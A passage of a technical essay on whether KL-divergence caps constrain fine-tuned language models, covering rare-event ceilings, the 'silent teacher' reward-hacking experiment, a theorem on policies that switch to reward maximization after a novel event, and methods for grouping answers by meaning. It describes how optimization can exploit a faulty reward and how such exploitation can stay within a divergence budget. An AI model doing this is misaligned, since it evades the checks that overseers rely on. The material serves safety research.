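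Measuring KL in both directions avoids the problem with little extra work. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a trained model with its base by computing KL(base || trained) on the base model's answers and KL(trained || base) on the trained model's answers. Summed over all the tokens of each answer, the second would give the string KL that a safety budget needs. The first would be a check on whether the trained model has dropped anything the base used to do. For agents that act in the world, the same issue arises with the distribution of states an agent visits, called its occupancy measure.

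### What a cap on the total allows

Now suppose that someone has measured the string KL properly, on the right prompt and the right texts, and has kept it below a cap of D nats. To see what the cap allows, pick any event that a text either contains or doesn't, such as giving a dangerous instruction. Let q be its probability under the base model and p its probability under the changed model. Sorting all texts into those with the event and those without it is a grouping into two classes, so by the data-processing inequality

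kl(p || q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ D,

where the lower-case kl stands for the KL between two yes-or-no distributions. The largest p that satisfies the inequality is the most that the cap allows.

If the base model produces an event once in a million texts, a cap of 1 nat on the divergence still allows the changed model to produce it with a probability p of about 9.5%. At that p, the two terms of the divergence are 0.095 · ln(0.095/0.000001), which is 1.09, and 0.905 · ln(0.905/0.999999), which is −0.09, and they add up to about 1 nat. A cap of 10 nats, which is 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, allows a p of about 76%.

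| Cap on the string KL | Average per token over 1,000 tokens | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.00001 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.0001 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 0.001 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 0.01 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

These are upper limits, and a model may stay far below them. It can reach them as model R did in the medicines example, by multiplying the probability of every text that contains the event by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. The wording term is then zero, so all the allowed divergence goes into changing the event's probability. Training tends towards this kind of change. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* describes the ideal result of KL-penalized training as the base distribution tilted by the reward. If the reward is high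 for texts with the event and low for all others, the tilt raises the probabilities of the first group by one factor and lowers the rest by another.

The base rate hardly matters in the table. Under a 1-nat cap, making the event a thousand times rarer in the base model lowers the ceiling only from 9.5% to 5.9%. The terms in the formula that involve only p add up to at least −ln 2, so p can be at most (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q), which depends on q only through its logarithm. For a 10-nat cap to keep an event below 0.1%, the base model would have to produce it less than about once in 10^4,346 texts, which no one could check for a real model.

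A cap on each answer's divergence also allows the event to happen repeatedly. With a cap of 0.1 nats per answer, the one-in-a-million event can happen in 1.2% of answers, so an assistant that handles 1,000 requests a day could produce it about 12 times a day.

The ceiling is this high because KL weights each log ratio by how often the changed model produces the outcome, so an outcome that has become 10,000 times more likely adds little if it is still uncommon. Max-divergence has no such weighting, and a 1-nat cap on it would keep the same event below three in a million. Total variation distance is a weaker constraint than KL. Under a cap of 0.01, a changed model could take an action one time in 100 that the base model never takes, which a finite KL would rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an optimizer maximizes a reward under a cap on total variation, only the actions that are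 optimal for the reward become more likely, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. Those are the actions to worry about if the reward is faulty.

Rare events matter most when they carry large rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study training with a KL penalty on a reward that contains errors. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, suppose the base model writes a text that the reward overrates by a million points once in a trillion tries. A changed model that writes such a text once in 1,000 tries gains 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If there are also texts that the reward overrates by a trillion points, and the base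 model writes one with probability 10^−24, then a model that writes one once in a million tries gains a million points on average, with a divergence of 0.00004 nats. The gain grows while the divergence shrinks, so no KL penalty prevents this.

With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty leads to policies of arbitrarily high real value. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

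### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether training under a KL cap would really produce the large changes in behaviour that the cap allows. They used a chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and the same model with a small network on top wrote the teacher's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The teacher's base model was plain Mixtral.

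The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a hard KL budget into the network. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software blended the network's preferred distribution with the base model's until the KL matched that amount. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

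With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty reply as neutral, which is worth 0.5. Empty turns take up few tokens, so more of them fitted into one episode, and the teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the agents never switched to single spacing, but they used almost all of their budget trying to reach silence and had moderate success.

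The agent used a large part of its divergence budget on leaving the teacher's first few lines empty, because the base model is unlikely to do that. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A fork works the same way, except that the silent agent had to choose several unlikely tokens before the base model became likely to continue the same way.

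GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the teacher worse when its training had allowed more KL divergence. It rated the base model's transcript better than that of the agent allowed 20 nats in 89% of pairs, and better than that of the agent allowed 10 nats in 85%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs, and than the 10-nat agent in 71%.

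The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budgets the same, which halved the KL per token. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their turns empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty because more of the transcript now came after the switch. Someone reasoning from KL per token would have expected the teacher to move closer to the base model. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune models to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

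A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to do every time what the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people whose writing the model imitates, because it had found something that people do even less often than the model does.

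The experiment was small, and Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The reward was crude, since nobody would deploy a teacher trained only on a sentiment score, and the base model dates from late 2023. A stronger base model might assign a much lower probability to a teacher falling silent, which would increase the divergence needed to switch to silence. Still, the experiment shows that an optimizer can use its whole divergence budget on one early change and keep the benefit for the rest of the episode.

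### Why better imitation may not help

Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests the problem would persist with a perfect imitator. Their base model is Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that no real computer could run. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its human demonstrators behave. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and then updates the weights as it observes the demonstrators.

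According to the theorem, once an event occurs that has never occurred before in the learner's history, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward for the rest of its life while its total KL from the imitator stays below a fixed amount. That amount depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, plus a number related to the target score and a constant. It does not depend on how long the agent acts or how careful the demonstrators were.

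The proof pairs each program that describes the demonstrators with a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and maximizes the reward from then on. If the second program needs k extra bits, its starting weight is at least 2^−k times the first's. Because the event has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so past data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights. The reward-maximizing programs together therefore hold at least a 2^−k share of the imitator's total weight. When the event occurs, the imitator assigns at least that much probability to reward-maximizing behaviour, so an agent that adopts this behaviour permanently diverges from the imitator by at most k · ln 2 nats.

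An agent doesn't have to wait long for a suitable event. It can copy the base model until one arrives, which leaves its whole KL budget for afterwards. More training data removes some opportunities, since an event that has already happened no longer counts, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL cap therefore hardly rises as the data grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

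How worrying this is depends on the size of k, the constant that covers the code for a search through possible plans. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but even 100 bits would use 69 nats, far more than the caps in their experiment. A fixed cap of 10 nats could therefore rule the policy out. The theorem is most worrying for caps that grow with the length of the task. A cap of 0.01 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, enough for a program of about 1,400 extra bits, and the agent can use the whole amount at once.

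The theorem also assumes that the reward-maximizing policy is harmful and that the agent is capable enough to find it. Today's language models are not Solomonoff inductors, and the experiment supports only part of the argument. It showed that a real model gives some probability to simple behaviour that people rarely show, and that training can exploit this. Silence was both simple and well rewarded in that one chat, but the experiment did not show that the best behaviour for a reward is generally simple. Cohen and colleagues attribute the problem to the base model rather than to KL, and propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

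## How changes of wording inflate the divergence

Rewording alone can produce as large a string KL as a dangerous change of behaviour. Suppose a base model always answers some question correctly and spreads that answer evenly over 1,000 phrasings. A changed model gives the same answer but always uses one of those phrasings. The string KL is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, and all of it belongs to the wording term because the meaning-level KL is zero. This is more than the 6.2 nats from raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in two.

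A changed model also diverges from the base if it varies its phrasing more. If the base uses one of 1,000 phrasings 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other 999, a changed model that uses all 1,000 equally often is 4.6 nats away. The large penalty that Lambert describes for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model applies equally to phrasings and actions.

### Habits of format, tone and length

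Even a five-sentence answer has 1,024 possible phrasings if each sentence has four equally likely versions. By the chain rule, a changed model that always uses the same version of each sentence adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the divergence per sentence. The total is 6.9 nats over five sentences and 28 over twenty.

Some habits add to the sum only once. Suppose the base model answers with a bulleted list one time in ten and the changed model always does. The first bullet adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but later bullets add little because the base model gives them a high probability once a list has started. The silent teacher's empty turns worked the same way. A habit of tone adds to the sum every time if earlier examples in the context don't make the base model more likely to repeat it. If the changed model opens each paragraph with a compliment, and the base model would do so only one time in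 50 whatever came before, each paragraph adds 3.9 nats.

A tendency to write longer answers can also add divergence, even if the extra sentences only repeat earlier ones. Suppose an answer can end after any sentence, and the base model stops at each one 20% of the time while the changed model stops 5% of the time. The average answer grows from 5 sentences to 20. Each decision whether to stop adds about 0.094 nats, and the changed model makes 20 of them on average, for a total of about 1.9 nats. The 15 extra sentences also give other changes in wording more chances to add divergence.

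### What training does to tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how ordinary assistant training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had an assistant model answer 1,000 queries, always taking its most likely token, and checked how the pretrained model ranked each token. The pretrained model also ranked it first 77.7% of the time. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama 2 and its chat version, the pretrained model ranked only 5% to 7% of tokens below third. These were mostly stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and safety disclaimers, while words that carried an answer's facts usually kept their rank. The KL divergence between the two models was highest at the start of answers and fell later.

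The researchers also showed that a pretrained model given a fixed prompt with as few as three examples in an assistant's style could match some trained assistants on their tests. This supports their view that the training mostly taught style.

Ranks are a coarse measure, however. If both models rank a token first but its probability rises from 50% to 95%, the KL at that position is about 0.5 nats, yet the method counts the position as unshifted. The list of frequently shifted tokens also includes "cannot" and "sorry", which can look like polite phrasing but can also start a refusal, which changes the meaning of an answer. Many of the tokens responsible for the gains in *Sparse but Critical* looked interchangeable, so a shift that looks harmless may still matter.

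Later studies compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems with each method. A stronger model wrote the examples for supervised training, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to models they had trained on reasoning problems made from computer programs.

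| Measure | Source | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level KL from the base on maths problems | Huan and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| Token-level KL from the base on an instruction-following test | Huan and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in a token's rank | Huan and colleagues | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Tokens that the base also ranks first | Zhang and colleagues | 78.9% | 95.1% |
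| Tokens that the base ranks below third | Zhang and colleagues | 5.5% | 0.2% |

Some of the supervised models' extra divergence plainly came from changes in style. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, 158 tokens changed rank in the supervised model's reply and 14 in the other model's. The 158 included many instances of "Wait", as well as "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which the model had picked up from worked maths solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training mostly shifted words for describing tasks, such as "requested" and "allowed", while reinforcement learning shifted words such as "count" and "sum". They conclude that supervised training taught their models how to present an answer as well as how to reason, though lists of words are weak evidence for that.

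The larger divergence did not bring a larger improvement. The supervised model in the first three rows of the table scored 16% on AIME 2024, up from 13% for the base, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 56%. The supervised model's score on the instruction-following test also fell from 69% to 41%, so its high KL was a fair warning, though it didn't show what had gone wrong.

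Judging by the table, a useful model could also easily exceed a KL cap. If the KLs in the table are averages per token, the model that learned the most maths is 42 nats from its base over a 500-token solution. In one of Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the KL from the reference model stayed below about 0.004 while the average answer grew from roughly 850 to 1,330 tokens. If that KL is also per token, the growth in length alone raised the upper bound on the total from 3.4 to 5.3 nats.

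### Teaching a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the wording on purpose and then checked whether the meaning had changed. Models often state an answer without hedging even when they would give a different one if asked again. For each of 5,654 factual questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from a model and estimated how often the other samples agreed with each one. They added a hedge to each answer to match its level of agreement, on a scale from "impossible" to "certain", and fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers.

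The string KL of such a change must be large. If the original model hedged this way in one of every 1,000 answers and the new one always did, the string KL would be at least 6.9 nats. To find out whether the answers had changed apart from the hedging, the researchers drew 20 answers per question from the original OLMo2 13B and 20 from a fine-tuned version. A language model sorted them into clusters of equivalent answers, and the researchers computed the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over the clusters. Total variation suits small samples because an answer that appears only among the fine-tuned model's 20 would make the estimated KL infinite.

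Two sets of 20 answers from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers measured that difference as a baseline. The fine-tuned models differed from the original by close to that amount. When the hedge was a separate sentence at the end, the shift was smaller than the one caused by prompting the original model to express uncertainty. Accuracy on three sets of questions fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

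This is good evidence that the models still favoured the same answers, but the clustering was designed to ignore hedges. It counts "Roger Michell directed Two of Us" and "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" as the same answer, although a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them. On the main test set, over half of one version's answers were labelled "impossible" or "almost impossible". These hedges are only wording to a user who wants to know which name the model ranks as most likely, but they are part of the meaning to a user deciding whether to trust that name.

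### The same reward for different amounts of KL

The amount of incidental change also depends on how developers optimize a model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. KL under best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step modifies the policy that the previous step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the researchers plotted true quality against the score they were optimizing instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

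The split into meaning and wording suggests one reason. Best-of-n sampling chooses only by score, so answers with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the base model, and the method adds no divergence between them. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that the network uses for everything it writes, so it can also shift the odds of phrasings that don't affect the score.

Even best-of-n can change wording unnecessarily if the scoring model gives higher scores to certain wording. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher, and report that they have seen optimized models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

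"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, because KL can overstate or understate it. Some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and increase KL without raising either the reward score or the true quality. Other changes are extremely small but well targeted, and could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A KL cap that best-of-n sampling stays well below might therefore stop reinforcement learning after much less improvement.

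KL was a better guide to true quality within a single method. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, true quality peaked at almost the same KL for both.

Aouad and colleagues kept KL as the measure of effort in their 2026 revision of these scaling laws. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, they trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then raised n as high as 8,192, which is about 8 nats, and recorded the best true quality reached. That peak grew with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained only about half. (For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well.)

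Aouad and colleagues' results hardly changed when they replaced best-of-n with tilting, which reweights the base model's answers according to their scores. But both procedures only reselect answers the base model has already written, so neither adds changes of wording that the score ignores. They left training a policy to future work. Their result supports using KL to rank how much effort went into this kind of selection, but it does not weaken Gao and colleagues' warning about reinforcement learning.

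### When odd wording may matter

Changes of wording are especially hard to tell from changes of meaning in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study language drift, in which this reasoning becomes ungrammatical, idiosyncratic or unreadable, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. Some drift is only rewording. One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Other drift changes what the words refer to. After reinforcement learning on school maths problems, a small Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

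Sullivan and Koller define drift as KL(human || model), where "human" is the distribution of human language. A safety budget uses the opposite direction, with the changed model first. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding correct final answers sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because its example texts are a fixed distance from human language. The paper also proves that capping drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but does not show by how much. The drift needed to reach a higher reward could be entirely in the answers.

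Their experiments used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained separately with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning on the school maths problems. Nobody can compute the KL from human language, so they had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The guesses were less successful for the Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning than for their supervised counterparts, even when the trained models had similar accuracy. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller argue that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour.

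It is debatable whether such drift is harmless. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which deleting illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the passages were not just noise or style. Sullivan and Koller's own models did not drift that far. The formula that splits the string KL is hard to apply to illegible passages, because a grader cannot tell which meaning class they belong to.

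### The cost to a safety budget

If the string KL is capped at 10 nats and the model always uses one phrasing in 1,000, 6.9 nats go to wording and 3.1 are left for changes of meaning. If quality depends only on meaning, the formula σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues limits the improvement to 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for the full 10 nats. In best-of-n sampling, 3.1 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 60 answers, and 10 nats to choosing the best of about 60,000.

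Raising the cap to 17 nats would make up for the rewording. But it would also allow a model that keeps the base's phrasing to always take an action the base takes one time in a million, since that needs only 13.8 nats.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates to a model, and 30 exceed the cap only because the style changed, while one exceeds it because of a dangerous change in behaviour. Reviewers will find one real problem in 31 alarms and may start approving flagged updates without checking them carefully.

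One remedy is to leave the wording term out of the penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) does this to control how often a model expresses each of several perspectives. Its method penalizes only a wrong mix of perspectives, so moving probability between paraphrases of the same view leaves the penalty unchanged. A safety budget built this way would not count harmless rephrasing, but it would also miss a change in hedging if the classes ignored hedges.

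## Grouping outputs by meaning and comparing the groups

A penalty or budget that ignores wording needs a way to tell which texts mean the same thing. This was easy in the medicines example, which had only four possible answers. A real model can phrase an answer in too many ways for anyone to add up the probabilities of every text that means "no", so researchers estimate the distribution over meanings from a sample of answers.

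To compare a changed model with its base on one prompt, researchers can sample answers from both models, pool and shuffle them, sort them by meaning into groups, and count each model's answers in each group. Dividing the counts by the sample sizes gives two distributions over the same groups, which researchers can compare using any divergence. Pooling and shuffling helps ensure that both models' answers are sorted in the same way, as the data-processing inequality requires.

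### Twenty answers from each model

Suppose a user asks a medical question whose correct answer is no, and we sample 20 answers from each model. The base model answers no 18 times and yes 2 times, while the changed model answers no 14 times and yes 6 times. The total variation distance is half of |0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1|, which is 0.2. KL(changed || base) is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1), or −0.18 + 0.33, which is about 0.15 nats.

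Unsafe advice seems to have tripled, but chance could easily have produced these counts. If we randomly split the 40 answers, 8 of which say yes, into two groups of 20, the groups would differ by at least this much about 24% of the time. With 100 answers from each model in the same proportions, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than one time in 1,000.

Small samples also push the estimated KL up. If both samples came from the same model, the estimate would still average roughly (k − 1)/n nats, where k is the number of groups and n is the number of answers from each model, as long as no group is nearly empty. For two groups and 20 answers from each model, this is 0.05 nats, a third of the value above. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would reduce the random error but not this bias. Comparing two samples from the same model, the baseline Eikema and colleagues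 used, would reveal it.

If none of the base model's 20 answers had been yes, the estimated KL would be infinite, even though the base model might well answer yes one time in 50. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. For no/yes splits of 20/0 and 14/6, adding 1 to every count gives a KL of 0.39 nats, while adding 0.1 gives 0.99. Total variation, which needs no smoothing, is 0.3.

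No divergence measure can detect harms that are too rare to appear in the sample. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in 100, the KL over meanings is 0.08 nats, but a sample of 20 answers from the changed model has an 82% chance of containing no dangerous ones. Seeing none in 20 rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 14%. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing. Developers who already know the harmful wording can compute each model's probability for it directly, but this covers only the wordings they thought of.

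### Entailment in both directions

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped answers by entailment in *Semantic Uncertainty*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and they count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Each answer has to be paired with its question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing.

Their algorithm puts the first answer in its own group. It then compares each later answer in turn with one member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the later one joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. The algorithm is called greedy because it never revises an earlier assignment. Forty pooled answers form 780 pairs, but if they fall into three groups, the algorithm makes fewer than 120 comparisons.

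DeBERTa, a small language model, made the comparisons. It had been trained on labelled sentence pairs to classify each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, meaning neither. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage.

Two-way entailment is a strict test. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives the example of one answer saying that mitochondria produce energy for the cells and another saying that they provide energy to cells in the body. The classifier did not judge that each answer entailed the other, apparently because the second adds a detail. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports a test on 1,000 pairs of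 correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This kind of error can make a change of style look like a change of meaning. Suppose the changed model in the 20-sample example also writes longer answers, and the classifier puts short and long refusals in separate groups. The base model's 18 refusals might split into 15 short and 3 long, and the changed model's 14 into 4 short and 10 long. The estimated KL over groups would then be 0.67 nats instead of 0.15, and the increase would come entirely from wording.

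### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can replace the classifier. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the greedy algorithm but gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or was neutral. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements.

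Asking the model about one pair of answers at a time is slow, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) puts all the answers into one prompt and has the model return a list with a group number for each answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore expressions of uncertainty, so "I guess Paris is the capital" goes in the same group as the plain statement. Like the clusters in the hedging study by Eikema and colleagues, these groups don't show changes in expressed doubt.

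A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of entailment in the two directions and takes the square root. If one answer entails another with probability 0.9 but the reverse has probability 0.1, the pair scores 0.3. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks several variants of a model whether two answers are the same and records the probability each variant gives to "yes". An answer joins a group only if every variant gives "yes" a probability of at least one half. A second, coarser grouping uses the highest probability instead, so groups merge if any variant favours "yes". Computing the divergence over both groupings would show how much it depends on doubtful cases.

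### Clusters of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. *MAUVE* (Pillutla et al., 2021) uses embeddings to score how close a model's writing is to human writing. It compares whole collections of text, while the methods above compare answers to one question.

Pimentel and colleagues studied why the MAUVE score works. They had GPT-2 models continue web texts from their first 10 words, and compared 5,000 texts from each model with 5,000 by people. They used GPT-2 XL to compute an embedding for each text, then sorted the 10,000 embeddings into 500 groups with k-means, which places a centre for each group and repeatedly moves it to the average of the embeddings nearest to it. They counted the human and model texts in each group, added 1 to every count, and computed several divergences. By the formula above,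 chance alone would add roughly 0.1 nats to a KL over this many groups.

MAUVE's groups poorly approximate the divergence over strings they were meant to estimate. Pimentel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the GPT-2 models assigned to their own texts with estimates from the group counts, and found a negative correlation. Estimates from simple models of five-word sequences, fitted to equally small samples, correlated strongly with the models' actual probabilities.

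Yet every divergence the researchers tried agreed more closely with human ratings of the writing when they computed it over groups instead of strings. They tested this by ranking eight systems with each divergence, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two ways of sampling. KL(model || human) over the same groups did slightly better than the divergence that MAUVE introduced, so the new divergence was not the reason for the improvement.

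To find out what the groups capture, Pimentel and colleagues took 5,000 articles written by people, altered half of them and measured their divergence from the unaltered half. Shuffling all the words or deleting common words such as "that" and "so" produced a very large divergence. Swapping the first halves of articles, which leaves individual sentences intact but makes each article incoherent, also had a clear effect. Deleting "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the divergence, and the resulting articles were closer to human writing by this measure than GPT-2 XL's text was. Cutting articles to a third of their length had a larger effect than deleting these three words.

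So the groups respond to syntax and coherence but can miss obvious errors, and Pimentel and colleagues warn that a system could exploit this to get a good score. The groups also aren't the kind of meaning classes that a safety budget needs. When fitted to general web text, the groups predicted a review's sentiment but not a text's topic or author. They predicted topic and author reasonably well only when fitted to collections that differed mainly in topic or author.

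In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed short answers to a single question, each together with the question, and group them with K-medoids. This method resembles k-means except that each group's centre is an actual answer that a person can read. The algorithm tries different numbers of groups, rejects any result with a group that is too loose, and stops adding groups when the separation between them hardly improves.

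### Grouping answers by what they do

For some tasks, a program can check directly whether two answers are equivalent. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups multiple-choice answers by the option they select and maths answers by whether the final results are mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning. Computer programs can go in the same group if they give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. This reliably ignores variable names and layout, but two programs that agree on every test may still differ on an untested input, such as an empty file or a negative number.

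Most tasks have no such check, and whether two answers count as the same depends on why the user asked. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, define two answers as functionally different if a user would see a meaningful difference between them for that task. Two solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, and two stories differ if their plots or settings differ, not just their vocabulary. The researchers distinguish eight kinds of task and give a language model the relevant definition for each.

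They tested this on 105 pairs of answers. Eleven people marked each pair as the same or different without seeing the definitions, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Three language models that had the definitions each correlated with that verdict at 0.90 or higher. The correlation was 0.78 for distances between embeddings, 0.63 for differences in vocabulary, and 0.60 for a classifier trained to detect functional differences in general. With only 15 pairs per kind of task, the results for individual tasks are rough. People agreed least on creative writing, where there may be no single correct grouping for a judge to find.

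### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues developed their method to measure how unsure a model is. Entropy is the average of −ln p over a model's outputs, and it is zero if the model always gives the same one. Semantic entropy is the same quantity computed over meaning classes:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c), summed over the classes c.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over texts is 0.94 nats. If we group the first two answers because they mean the same thing, their group has a probability of 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

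Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers. They sampled ten answers per question and tested whether wrong answers came with higher entropy than right ones. When one wrong answer was compared with one right answer, the wrong one came with higher semantic entropy 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 69% for entropy over texts. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as adding up their probabilities, so the method also works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

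Semantic entropy describes one model, so it can't replace a divergence between two. If the base model answers no 90% of the time and the changed model answers yes 90% of the time, both have a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, while the KL between them is 1.76 nats. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not detect when a model is confidently wrong, for instance because it learned to mislead in training. Semantic entropy falls when training makes a model consistently give the same harmful answer, just as it does when training makes a model consistently give the right one.

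Studies of semantic entropy during training have also reached different conclusions because they group different things. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) clustered short phrases from models' maths solutions by meaning and kept the types that appeared in many solutions, such as "let's try a different approach". During reinforcement learning, the entropy over these types rose while the entropy of the next-token distributions fell.

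Saha, Sharma and colleagues (*BODHI*, 2026) instead asked how many different steps a model might take from one point in a solution. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems and used a language model to merge equivalent steps into a tree for each problem. After reinforcement learning, models had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings than versions trained to imitate another model's solutions, and their own continuations covered fewer meanings. The two findings are compatible, because a model could use a wider range of phrases across a whole solution while having fewer options at each step. Neither finding measures how far the model has moved from its base.

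### How well the groups match human judgement

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, checked several methods against one person's groupings of responses. They sampled 100 GPT-4o-mini responses to each of 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person on whether two responses belonged together. The embedding method is DBSCAN, which links answers that lie within a chosen distance, or radius, of each other in crowded regions.

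| Method | Questions where the person found several meanings | Questions where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, language model as judge | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, small classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 82% | 77% |
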